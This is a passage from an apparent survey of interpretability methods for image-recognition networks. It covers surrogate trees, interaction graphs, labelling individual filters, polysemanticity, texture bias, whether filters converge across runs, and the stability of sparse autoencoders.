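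The property lets the algorithm recognise the steps of the hidden tree by testing whether a weighted sum of the activations reproduces a candidate path. This helps it avoid the search through 3ⁿ possible rules that made rule extraction so slow. If all inputs are equally likely, the running time is polynomial in the size of the tree, d, m, τ and the largest length of φ(x). The previous best method could only query the network, and its running time grew faster than any polynomial in the size of the tree, though it did not need the assumption. For other input distributions, the running time and the number of examples are polynomial in 2^r, where r is the depth of the tree, so the guarantee is useful mainly for shallow trees.

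Boix-Adserà also tested the algorithm on deep networks trained to imitate decision trees, and it extracted trees from them. This shows that the property can arise through ordinary training, but the test covered only networks for which a small tree was known to exist. Boix-Adserà points out that many networks learn functions that no small tree can compute, and considers using linear representations a more important contribution than the tree algorithm.

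The result therefore does not yet offer a way to turn an image classifier into a readable tree. It requires yes-or-no inputs, which pixels are not. The bits that ERIC derives from filters are yes-or-no values, but they discard the strengths of the filters' responses, which also affect the network's output. There is considerable evidence that networks represent many high-level features linearly, but the assumption requires a linear representation of every step in one particular tree.

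Boix-Adserà also proves that if every network in a class has surrogates that match it as closely as desired, then reaching an error rate of ε with a failure probability of at most δ takes a number of examples proportional to log(1/δ)/ε. This number does not depend on how complicated the networks or surrogates are. No such guarantee covers the more common task of finding the best imperfect surrogate, which can take many more examples. The theorem also does not provide a fast algorithm.

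### Splitting a score into interactions

Ren, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, seek exact agreement on a much smaller set of inputs. They divide one image into n regions and run the network on every combination of visible and hidden regions, filling the hidden ones with fixed baseline values, such as an average colour. Let v(S) be the network's score when only the regions in the group S are visible. The Harsanyi interaction of S is

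I(S) = Σ_T (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T),

where the sum runs over every group T contained in S, including the empty group and S itself, and |S| is the number of regions in S. The name comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who used the same quantity to analyse what groups of players gain by cooperating.

Suppose the score for "bird" is 0 with nothing visible, 2 with only the head, 1 with only the wing, and 5 with both. The head's interaction is 2 − 0 = 2 and the wing's is 1 − 0 = 1. The interaction between them is 5 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 2, which is the amount the pair adds beyond what the head and wing contribute separately. This interaction works like a logical AND because it adds to the score only when both regions are visible. The three interactions add up to 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, the score of the full image.

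The same addition gives the score of every masked image:

v(S) = Σ_T I(T), where T again runs over every group contained in S.

With only the head visible, for instance, the sum contains only the head's interaction and equals 2. Algebra guarantees this agreement, because each interaction is a group's score minus the interactions of all the smaller groups inside it, so adding them back must return the score. The formula would work equally well for a network with random weights, or for any list of numbers.

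Ten regions give 1,024 scores and 1,024 interactions, so the conversion alone doesn't simplify anything. The empirical claim is that the interactions are sparse, meaning that a few are large and the rest are close to zero. This isn't true of every possible network. For example, if a network scored 1 when an odd number of the ten regions was visible and 0 otherwise, the interactions of all 1,023 nonempty groups would be nonzero, and the largest would have a magnitude of 512.

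If the interactions are sparse, Ren and colleagues can keep the large ones and draw them as an And-Or graph. The regions are at the bottom, AND nodes combine them into groups, and the top node adds up the effects. Groups can share nodes, so if the network responds to "beak, eye and wing" and also to "beak, eye and tail", one node for "beak and eye" can serve both.

*Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) adds interactions that work like a logical OR. Without them, even simple redundancy makes the graph complicated. For example, if any one of three regions is enough to raise the score from 0 to 1, the graph needs seven AND interactions, each equal to 1 or −1, instead of a single OR interaction.

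A surrogate that keeps only the large interactions is no longer guaranteed to match the network exactly. Dropping 994 of the 1,024 interactions, each equal to 0.01, would cause an error of 9.94 on the full image, almost twice the bird's entire score. Small interactions of opposite sign would largely cancel out, so the error has to be measured on the masked images. Ren and colleagues report that their simplified graphs lose little accuracy.

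### Evidence for sparsity, and what it depends on

Ren and colleagues found sparse interactions in networks trained on images, text and tables. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023), Li and Zhang report that well-trained networks tend to have sparse interactions, and that many of the same interactions recur across images of a class and across networks trained on the same task. They also report that a recurring interaction usually pushes the class score in the same direction. The recurrence is the more interesting result because the algebra does not require two images to share their large interactions.

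Sparsity alone is weaker evidence that a network has learned concepts. A score that is just a weighted sum of ten regions has at most ten interactions, even if the weights are random. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives in DNNs*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) proved that interactions are sparse under three conditions: there are no interactions among very large groups of regions, the average score rises as more regions become visible, and it does not fall too steeply as regions are masked. The theorem gives good reason to think that sparsity is not an accident of a few examples. But the conditions concern how smoothly the score responds to masking, and a network could meet them without having learned anything a person would call a concept.

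Masked images also differ from the photographs the network was trained on. A bird's head on a grey background might get a low score because the unfamiliar grey rectangles lower it, and the interactions would include that effect. The graph would still correctly describe the network's behaviour on masked images, but the network's behaviour on whole photographs might have different causes.

The interactions also depend on the baseline. Suppose that filling the hidden regions with black instead of grey changes the score for the head alone from 2 to 4 and leaves the other three scores unchanged. The head's interaction becomes 4 and the interaction between head and wing becomes 5 − 4 − 1 = 0, so the AND node disappears from the graph even though the network and the original photograph have not changed.

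Ren and colleagues learn the baseline values, starting from the average and allowing only small changes. This avoids an arbitrary choice of colour, but they choose the values partly to make the interactions sparser, so some of the sparsity comes from the fitting. Li and Zhang likewise choose how to divide each score between AND and OR interactions so that few large ones remain. Applying the same fitting to a network with random weights would show how much sparsity the fitting can produce by itself.

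The choice of regions matters for a similar reason. Twelve regions require 4,096 runs of the network and twenty require more than a million, so the regions must be few and therefore large. If a person outlines the head, wing and tail, every node in the graph will be a combination of those parts, whether or not the network divides birds that way. For the network that recognised cows by the grass, separate regions for cow and grass would correctly give the grass a large interaction and the cow almost none. If one region contained both the cow's legs and the grass around them, the method would credit that whole region, and someone might well label it "legs" even though the network was relying on the grass.

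## Whether one filter stands for one part

The exact trees work without names for filters, but many other methods depend on them. ERIC's rule for streets uses a crowd filter, and the tree of part contributions can attribute most of a score to head filters. Such explanations are wrong if the crowd filter also responds to hedges, or if the network represents a head with a dozen filters that all have other uses. Researchers call a filter polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things.

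Much of the evidence comes from AlexNet, a CNN from 2012 with five convolutional layers. It concerns ordinary training, without the filter loss.

### Matching filters to labelled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored filters against Broden, a collection of photographs with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts, objects and scenes. For each filter, they find the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed. They then enlarge each feature map to the size of the photograph and mark the pixels above the threshold. The filter's score for a concept is

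IoU = pixels both marked and in the concept / pixels marked, in the concept, or both,

with both counts added up over the images. This is true intersection over union, unlike NeSyFOLD's score. If a filter's best score exceeds 0.04, it counts as a detector and takes that concept's name.

A threshold of 0.04 is very low. If the marked pixels and the dog pixels each total 1,000, an overlap of 77 is enough to pass, so a "dog" filter could have 92% of its marked pixels outside dogs. But a much higher threshold would exclude some good detectors, because each filter marks only 0.5% of positions. If sky covers 10% of all pixels, a filter that marks only sky scores about 0.05. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

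They also asked people to judge the filters of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Raters saw the image patches that activated each filter most strongly and decided whether a description fitted most of them. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) breaks down the results by type of concept. The last column of the table gives the share of interpretable filters for which raters accepted the name Network Dissection had assigned.

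| Layer | Filters | Interpretable | Object filters | Part filters | Automatic names accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 59% | 2 | 0 | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 49% | 22 | 0 | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 64% | 109 | 13 | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 67% | 127 | 17 | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 76% | 114 | 16 | 71% |

People could describe what three quarters of the last layer's filters meant, which is encouraging for naming nodes after filters. But only 16 of the 256 filters detected object parts. The training task probably explains some of this, since a whole object such as a bed is a part of a scene such as a bedroom. The automatic names were right for only about half of the layer's filters, and the raters judged each filter only by its strongest responses.

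### Rotating the axes

A filter is one axis of a layer's activation space, and any other direction in that space is a weighted mixture of filters. An influential result from 2013 suggested that single filters were no easier to interpret than random mixtures. If so, there would be no particular reason to use single filters, rather than mixtures, as the nodes of a graph.

Bau and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the 256 axes of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Suppose one filter responds to dogs and another to cars. Rotating their axes by 45 degrees gives a new axis, 0.71 × dog + 0.71 × car, that responds to both. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can reverse it and produce exactly the same output.

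Rotating the activations cut the number of different concepts with a matching detector by 80%. Accuracy hardly changed when Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers, reaching 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. So a network's accuracy does not depend on having interpretable filters, even though ordinary training produced them.

This is good evidence for naming filters rather than arbitrary directions. The remaining 20% is a useful baseline for how many concepts match even random mixtures. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, also substantially reduced the number of detectors, though it slightly raised AlexNet's accuracy. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learns.

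### How many filters respond to parts

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, looked specifically for object parts. They took photographs with boxes drawn around 105 kinds of part, such as horse ears and car wheels, and ran them through an AlexNet trained to detect objects. They treated each peak in a feature map as a detection and measured average precision, which is high only if a filter finds most examples of a part with few false alarms.

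The researchers made the test easy by showing the network cropped objects from its own training images, training a separate model to adjust each detection's position and size, and searching for the best combination of filters for each part. Even so, only 34 of the 105 parts passed a fairly lenient threshold of 30% average precision. Large parts scored highest, with 72.3% for horse torsos compared with 6.6% for horse ears.

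For 71 parts, some combination of filters detected at least half of the examples, but often with many false positives. A surrogate that treats such filters as part detectors would therefore often mark a part as present when it isn't.

In a second experiment, annotators looked at the ten images of each object class that most activated each filter in the last convolutional layer, and named a concept if it appeared in at least seven. On average, 7% of the filters responded to a part of the object, 3% to background and 10% to something else, such as a colour or a group of parts. The annotators found no consistent concept for 78%. The share of filters with a recognisable meaning is much lower than in the scene network, partly because the annotators judged each filter on every class, including classes without the part it detects, such as cats for a wheel filter.

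The results are better for the filters that most affect the output. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set each filter to zero and measured how much the class score fell. On average, nine of the 256 filters had a clear effect on a given class. Removing these filters lowered the average score from 69.2 to 20.6, while removing all the others lowered it only to 40.4.

Of these influential filters, 40% responded to parts and only 18% had no identifiable concept. A tree that includes only filters with large effects can therefore use readable names much more often than a graph of the whole layer. But more than half of the influential filters did not respond to one specific named part, so a method that assigns every filter to a body part would mislabel many of them.

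### One concept, several filters

Bau and colleagues looked for the concept that best fits each filter. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, instead started from each concept and asked how many filters the network needs to represent it. They learned one weight per filter and predicted the concept's location with

M = σ(Σ w_k · on_k),

where on_k is 1 wherever filter k exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere, and σ is the S-shaped curve used in the soft tree. A pixel belongs to the predicted region if M is above 0.5. Using a single filter amounts to setting all the other weights to zero.

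The table shows how often the learned combination did at least as well as the best single filter in AlexNet. Segmentation means marking a concept's pixels, and classification means deciding whether the concept appears anywhere in the image.

| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

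These percentages are less informative than they look, because a combination can always match the best single filter by giving it all the weight. It should score lower only if training goes wrong, and Fong and Vedaldi attribute most of these failures to concepts with very few examples or very small objects. The size of the improvement is better evidence. In the supervised networks they tested, combinations typically scored two to four times as high as single filters.

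When the task was to mark a concept's pixels, performance peaked at about eight filters for parts and 16 for objects. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses the 16-filter version as one of its baselines. When the task was to decide whether a concept was present, performance for most categories stopped improving at about 50 filters.

A head node tied to one filter would therefore miss much of the layer's information about heads. This supports Kowal and colleagues' use of patterns across a whole layer as nodes. However, Fong and Vedaldi trained their weights to find the concept, so the results show what information the filters contain, not whether the network combines the filters as those weights do.

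A single filter's name still often describes part of what the filter does. For 82% of concepts, the individual scores of filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer correlated significantly with their weights in the combination.

Fong and Vedaldi also warn against judging filters by their strongest responses. The best single filter for dogs looks convincing on its top images but doesn't exceed its threshold on many other photographs of dogs. ERIC and NeSyFOLD label each filter using the ten images that activate it most strongly, so their labels are open to this objection.

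### One filter, several concepts

Olah and colleagues describe an InceptionV1 filter that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. They considered whether these might share some subtle feature, but the images they generated to activate the filter showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with nothing obvious in common. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a similar filter that responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows, and paws in pictures of cats. They thought it might be detecting something common to all three that people don't notice.

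A shared filter can still have a single meaning. Fong and Vedaldi found one that helped to locate sheep, horses and cows, and it seemed to respond to the torso of a farm animal, which was not in the list of labels.

Polysemantic filters are a particular problem for graphs with edges. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected filters have five meanings each, the one connection between them stands for 25 possible relationships. They suspect that networks share filters between features because there are more features to represent than filters. This fits an experiment by Bau and colleagues. When they tripled the number of filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, many more concepts had their own detector, although adding more filters beyond that made little difference.

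The explanatory graph splits each mixed, or polysemantic, filter into several nodes by position. *PURE* (2024) instead splits such a filter according to the circuits in earlier layers that activate it. If fur and whisker filters drive the response in one group of images and metal and headlight filters drive it in another, the method treats the two kinds of response as separate features. Learned dictionaries replace the filters with a new, larger set of features.

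Olah and colleagues nevertheless believe, after thousands of hours of studying individual filters, that most filters or directions are understandable. Their best-supported example is curve detectors, which respond to artificial curves at the expected angle. When the researchers rotated a photograph of a curve, one detector gradually switched off as the next switched on. These tests are much stronger evidence than a few matching photographs, but they cover simple filters that few surrogates use as nodes.

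### Testing a label on new images

Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, tested labels for hidden units on photographs they had not used to choose the labels. They studied 64 units in a fully connected layer of a ResNet50V2 rather than convolutional filters, but the same difficulty arises for a rule that uses a labelled unit in either kind of layer.

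For each unit, a logic program searched about two million Wikipedia categories for a label that separated images with strong responses from images with weak ones. The researchers then searched Google Images for the label and checked whether the unit responded to the results. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its images activated the unit, and 20 labels met this threshold. On a further set of images, 19 of the 20 units responded significantly more to images of their own label than to images of the others.

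| Label | Target images that activate the unit | Other images that activate the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Fireplace and coffee table | 81% | 15% |
| Mountain and bushes | 100% | 25% |
| Crosswalk | 91% | 29% |
| Skyscraper (first of two units) | 97% | 56% |
| Lid and soap dispenser | 100% | 80% |
| Central reservation | 98% | 85% |

A label can thus have strong statistical support and still be a poor predictor of what is in an image that activates the unit. If one photograph in 20 contains a crosswalk, the rates in the table imply that only about 14% of the photographs that activate the crosswalk unit contain one. The true figure may be higher, because some of the "other" images came from searches such as "road and car" and could easily contain unlabelled crosswalks.

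Dalal and colleagues also report inconsistent numbers. They say they count a unit as active if it reaches at least 80% of its maximum, which makes the threshold 8.72 for the crosswalk unit, and they report that 91% of crosswalk images activate it. But the average response to those images was only 4.17, which is impossible if that many exceeded 8.72. The percentages probably include much weaker responses. A stricter threshold might separate crosswalks from other images better, but it would miss more crosswalks.

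### Predicting a filter's response

Another test of a filter's explanation is whether it helps people predict what the filter will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people images that illustrated a filter's behaviour, then asked them which of two new photographs would activate the filter more. People were right 92% of the time after seeing natural photographs and 82% after seeing synthetic images designed to activate the filter, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

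These scores are high, but the task was to tell a photograph with a very strong response from one with a very weak response, so we can infer little from them about responses near the threshold of a logical rule.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the same kind of test on nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. More than 130,000 responses showed that neither larger networks nor larger training sets made filters easier to interpret. None of the newer networks was more interpretable than GoogLeNet, from 2014. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the human participants with an automatic score and applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units, so results from AlexNet may make current networks seem more interpretable than they are.

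Synthetic images can also mislead, because they show something that can activate a filter, which may not be what activates it in practice. Olah and colleagues value them because everything in such an image is there to activate the filter. But Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, built networks in which the synthetic images showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the filters behaved on photographs. They also found that ordinary networks process synthetic images very differently from natural ones.

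### Parts without their positions

Even if every part filter were labelled perfectly, the explanatory graph's spatial edges would not show that the network uses how the parts are arranged. A horse's ear lies above its face in almost every photograph, so the graph will contain an edge linking the two whether or not the network uses this.

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes BagNet, a network that cannot use the spatial arrangement of image patches. BagNet is a ResNet-50 changed so that each entry in its last feature map depends on only a small patch of the image. It computes class scores for every patch and averages them. If an ear patch scores 6 for "horse", a hoof patch 3 and a grass patch 0, the average is 3 wherever the patches are. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct class was among BagNet's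 five highest scores for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs.

This shows that a network can classify most of these photographs without knowing how distant parts fit together. Ordinary CNNs do not necessarily work this way, but Brendel and Bethge found signs that they partly do. They generated versions of photographs that kept the local textures but scrambled the overall layout. VGG-16, the main network in the explanatory-graph experiments, had the right class in its top five for 79.4% of these images, compared with 90.1% of the originals. In many of the scrambled images, the spatial relations encoded by an explanatory graph's edges would no longer hold, even though the network's answer stayed the same.

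In *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) made images in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 96% of the time, and a ResNet-50's only 22%. The most important filters in such a network may respond to skin or fur anywhere on the animal. A graph of parts would have to divide that response among the head, neck and torso, though the network might not separate them.

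The preference for texture depends on the training data. The researchers repainted the training photographs in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose shape over texture 81% of the time. Its top-five accuracy on repainted images was 79.0%, compared with 48.9% for a BagNet with 33-pixel patches trained the same way. Ordinary CNNs can therefore learn larger shapes when small patches are not enough.

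There is also direct evidence that networks trained on normal photographs respond to the spatial arrangement of parts. In InceptionV1's car circuit, the weights favour an arrangement with windows above wheels. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that blacking out certain parts, such as the wheels of a bicycle, greatly reduced the class score. This shows that the parts matter but does not test whether their positions do, because the remaining parts stayed in place.

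In *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Not Biased Towards Texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues also question the texture experiments. They argue that making a network choose between two conflicting clues does not measure how much it relies on either. They removed shape, texture or colour from images, one feature at a time, and found that CNNs relied mainly on local shape. Newer architectures and training methods reduced this reliance.

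BagNet's success is compatible with the use of local shape, because a 33-by-33-pixel patch can contain an eye and the surrounding fur in their usual arrangement. Short edges in an explanatory graph, such as ear to face, are therefore more likely to reflect something the network uses than long ones, such as head to tail. One could test each edge directly by moving one part of a photograph, leaving the others in place, and measuring the change in the class score.

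## Whether the same parts return in other networks and other runs

A label such as "horse torso" may describe a filter perfectly, yet training from a different random start might produce an equally accurate network with no torso filter. Many methods of analysing a network also start at random, so a second analysis of the same network might find different parts. Location instability, which Zhang and colleagues used to evaluate the explanatory graph, cannot detect either problem because it only measures whether one detector stays on the same part from image to image.

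If a retrained network has no crowd filter, ERIC's rule about crowds may still be right about the original network, but it would be wrong to conclude that CNNs in general recognise streets by their crowds. It is more worrying if a second analysis of the same network finds no sign of crowds. The network has not changed, so either one analysis missed something or the parts depend on how the analysis was done.

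### Retraining AlexNet

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four AlexNet networks on ImageNet from different random starting weights. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 58.65% to 58.84%. The researchers compared filters by correlating their responses across the validation images, then looked for each filter's best match in the same layer of another network.

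The next table shows how many filters in the first network had a match in the second with a correlation above 0.5.

| Layer | Filters | Share with a match | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 83% | 80 |
| 2 | 256 | 63% | 161 |
| 3 | 384 | 37% | 142 |
| 4 | 384 | 8% | 31 |
| 5 | 256 | 25% | 64 |

A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient standard, since one filter's response then accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other's. Even so, three quarters of the filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer have no match that meets it. The best pairs in each layer are nearly identical, but they are not typical of the later layers. ERIC, NeSyFOLD and the tree of part contributions all take their filters from the top of the network.

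The early layers match much better, but even a good match needs a baseline. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, paired the filters of small ResNets one to one and measured the average correlation, which hardly changed when they made the networks up to 32 times wider. In all but the narrowest networks, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones. Random filters may all respond to similar simple properties, such as brightness, so a match does not necessarily mean two networks have learned the same thing.

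### The same information in different filters

Two networks can contain the same information even if their filters do not match. Suppose one network has a dog filter and a car filter whose responses are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Another network has two filters that compute 0.71 × dog + 0.71 × car and 0.71 × dog − 0.71 × car. No filter in one network correlates above 0.71 with any filter in the other, but adding the two mixed filters recovers the dog response exactly, up to a constant factor. The two sets of filters span the same subspace, meaning that any weighted sum of one set is also a weighted sum of the other. If a network mixes eight such responses evenly, the best correlation falls to 0.35, which would not count as a match in the table.

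To compare two networks, Li and colleagues predicted each filter in one from a weighted sum of the filters in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. On average, 4.7 filters were enough to predict a first-layer filter fairly well, and 2.5 were enough for a second-layer filter. They also clustered filters from both networks together. One cluster contained four filters from one network and three from the other, all responding to green objects.

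Li and colleagues concluded that networks learn the same small subspaces but not the same filters within them, but the evidence comes mainly from the first two layers. In the first layer, the prediction error was 0.16 with the best penalty and 0.52 with the strongest. In the fourth layer, the errors were 0.42 and 0.49, so even the best mapping predicted little. They could not tell whether the networks really differed there or the mapping had trained badly.

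Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, defined a shared subspace more strictly. A group of filters in one network matches a group in another if weighted sums of each group can reproduce every filter in the other, to within a set error. To find the largest match, their algorithm starts with all the filters in one layer of each network. It repeatedly deletes any filter that the other network's remaining filters cannot reproduce, until every remaining filter can be reproduced. By this measure, almost all convolutional layers had very low similarity.

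This is evidence against stable subspaces, but the test can miss information that two networks share. Suppose one network has the filters s + p and s − p, and the other has s + q and s − q, where s is a response to dogs, and p and q are equally strong responses to unrelated things. Adding the filters within each network gives 2s, so both networks represent dogs perfectly. Yet neither network can reproduce any of the other's filters, so the algorithm would delete all four.

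Brown and colleagues found that only some sets of filters work well in a network. They took a small CNN and randomly rotated the weighted sums in one layer, before the nonlinear step. They then froze that layer, retrained the later ones, and repeated the process layer by layer. The error rose about as much as when they gave the frozen layers random weights. The rotation that Bau and colleagues applied to AlexNet was harmless because the next layer could reverse it. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the nonlinear step came after the rotation and discarded different information than it would have without the rotation, and retraining could not recover what was lost.

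Some sets of filters are therefore much better than others, but several can work equally well. Early random differences seem to influence which set a network learns. When Brown and colleagues trained pairs of networks that shared the same two frozen blocks at the start, the networks' filters matched significantly better. This held for vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a modern CNN.

### Units shared by different models

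Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, looked for units that recur in models with different architectures and training. They used three ResNet-50s, two vision transformers and three image generators. A unit in a generator matched a unit in another model if each was among the five units most correlated with the other. They kept the units that had matches in all the models they were comparing, and typically found about 50 shared concepts, such as heads, hands, contours and skin tone.

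They do not report what share of the units this is, but it must be small. A ResNet-50 has about 22,700 filters, so even if each concept included ten, 50 concepts would cover only about 2%. The share would probably be higher for just two models, because a unit would need fewer matches. The standard is loose in another respect, since two units with a correlation of only 0.2 can match if neither has many better partners. The researchers also warn that correlations can be spurious. In a picture of a dog whose tongue was not visible, matched units in two models responded where the tongue would normally be.

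Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted shared units in vision transformers with up to five billion parameters. This time, two units matched only if each was the other's closest match. Larger models had more matched units, but these made up a smaller share of the total. The number of matched units grew in proportion to the total number of units raised to a power of about 0.5 to 0.7. If a model grows from 40,000 to 600,000 units, the matches increase four- to sevenfold and the matched share falls by more than half.

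The controls are good. When the researchers shuffled one model's activations so that they no longer matched the same image positions, only 20 to 100 matches remained. Untrained networks also produced very few. DINOv3 was an exception to the main result, as it showed no clear trend with model size. Dravid and colleagues suspect that the extra constraints in its training changed how its units divide up features.

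GPT-5.4 also rated whether the images that most activated a unit shared a single feature. In larger models, this was more common for matched units and less common for unmatched ones. The ratings are imperfect. When GPT-5.4 predicted which new images would activate a unit, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Dravid and colleagues suggest that networks represent their most important features in separate units and mix the rest differently in each network. This would explain why the matched units are easier to interpret. But it would also mean that most units are polysemantic and specific to one network, and so would be poor nodes for a general account of how networks recognise things.

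### Rewriting activations with a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces units with a large dictionary of learned directions in activation space. It takes the activations at one position in a layer, a, and rewrites them as a sum of a few dictionary entries. An encoder first calculates a strength for every entry,

z = σ(Wa + b),

where W and b are learned and σ is a nonlinear step that leaves most strengths at zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations as

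â = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where d₁, d₂ and so on are the dictionary entries. A standard SAE learns W, b and the entries together by minimising

‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second penalises using many entries or high strengths. A TopK SAE instead keeps only the K largest strengths and sets the others to zero.

For example, suppose a layer has two filters and the dictionary has three entries: (1, 0) for the front of a car, (0, 1) for grass, and (0.6, 0.8) for a cat's face. Both filters are polysemantic, because each responds to cats and to one other thing. The activation (3, 4) could be 3 × car + 4 × grass or 5 × cat. Both reconstruct it exactly, but the strengths add up to 7 in the first and 5 in the second, so the penalty on their sum is lower for the cat reading.

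SAEs can find features that are hard to see in individual units. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on InceptionV1's early layers and found curve detectors that fill gaps in the known family of curve filters. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives examples of features spread across layers, which a single-layer dictionary would only partly represent.

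However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that SAEs cannot rely on reconstruction alone to separate two features that always occur together. For the network that recognised cows by the grass, a single entry for "cow on grass" could reconstruct the activations on its training photographs as well as separate entries for cow and grass could. Using one entry instead of two would also reduce the penalty.

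### Same activations, different dictionaries

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained each type of SAE four times on the same activations, changing only the random seed. To compare two dictionaries, they scaled every entry to length 1 and paired the entries one to one so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. They call this average the stability.

The next table gives results for 2,000-entry dictionaries on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. The NMF methods are older ways of learning a dictionary. The last column shows how much of the variation in the activations each dictionary reproduces.

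| Method | Stability | Variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| Standard SAE | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% |

The TopK SAE reproduces the activations well, but its dictionary changes a lot from run to run. In one comparison of two runs, no entry in the second run had a cosine similarity above 0.58 with the first run's second most important entry for "rabbit".

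Fel and colleagues suggest, as a first approximation, that a stability of about 0.5 means half the concepts recur and half are new. The average alone does not establish this, because it would be the same if every entry had shifted by about 57 degrees. The score is well above chance, since random directions in DINOv2's 768-dimensional space would score only about 0.1. The two dictionaries therefore have a lot in common, but a person could easily get different explanations from them.

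Language models have the same problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 entries on a layer of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features recurred across seeds. As in the DINOv2 results, TopK SAEs were less stable than those with the standard penalty. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar point in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

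### Tying the dictionary to real activations

Fel and colleagues' remedy is to build every dictionary entry from real activations. They first summarise the activations of the whole dataset as 32,000 cluster centres, C. The dictionary is then

D = WC + Λ,

where each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, so each row of WC is a weighted average of the centres. With centres at (2, 0) and (0, 2) and weights of 0.25 and 0.75, for instance, the average is (0.5, 1.5). The strict version, the archetypal SAE, omits Λ. The relaxed version allows a small correction, which lets it reconstruct the activations almost as well as a TopK SAE.

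The relaxed version's stability of 0.927 is a large improvement over 0.542, but a method that always returned the same arbitrary directions would score 1. The researchers' pseudocode starts each dictionary entry at one of the cluster centres, in a fixed order. If the four runs used the same centres, they started from the same dictionary, which may explain some of the stability. Similarly, networks matched better when Brown and colleagues gave them the same early layers.

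Two other tests give better evidence that the new entries are meaningful. One compared the dictionary with the class weight vectors in a network's final layer. For a ResNet-50, the average cosine similarity between a class's vector and the closest entry was 0.23 to 0.33 with a TopK SAE, depending on dictionary size, and about 0.62 with the best relaxed version. This is encouraging, but the comparison may favour entries built from averages of activations, because a class's weight vector often points roughly towards that class's average activation.

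The other test used images that each combined four objects, such as gems, from known sets of 9 to 20. Fel and colleagues checked whether each object had a dictionary entry that showed when it was present. On a ResNet, accuracy was 96.0% for the relaxed version and 81.5% for the TopK SAE. The TopK result is worse than it sounds, because an entry that never activated would be right 56% to 80% of the time if all the objects were equally common. The researchers also set the dictionary size to the exact number of objects, which nobody would know for a real network.

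*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one set of concepts on several networks. The same concept strengths, z, must reconstruct the activations of every network, using a separate dictionary for each. This makes it easy to see how a concept appears in each network. But the method gives every concept an entry in every network's dictionary, so the shared list is not evidence that the networks learned the same concepts. It would be better evidence if removing a concept made the reconstruction worse for all of them.

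### Real parts, shared subspaces or products of the method

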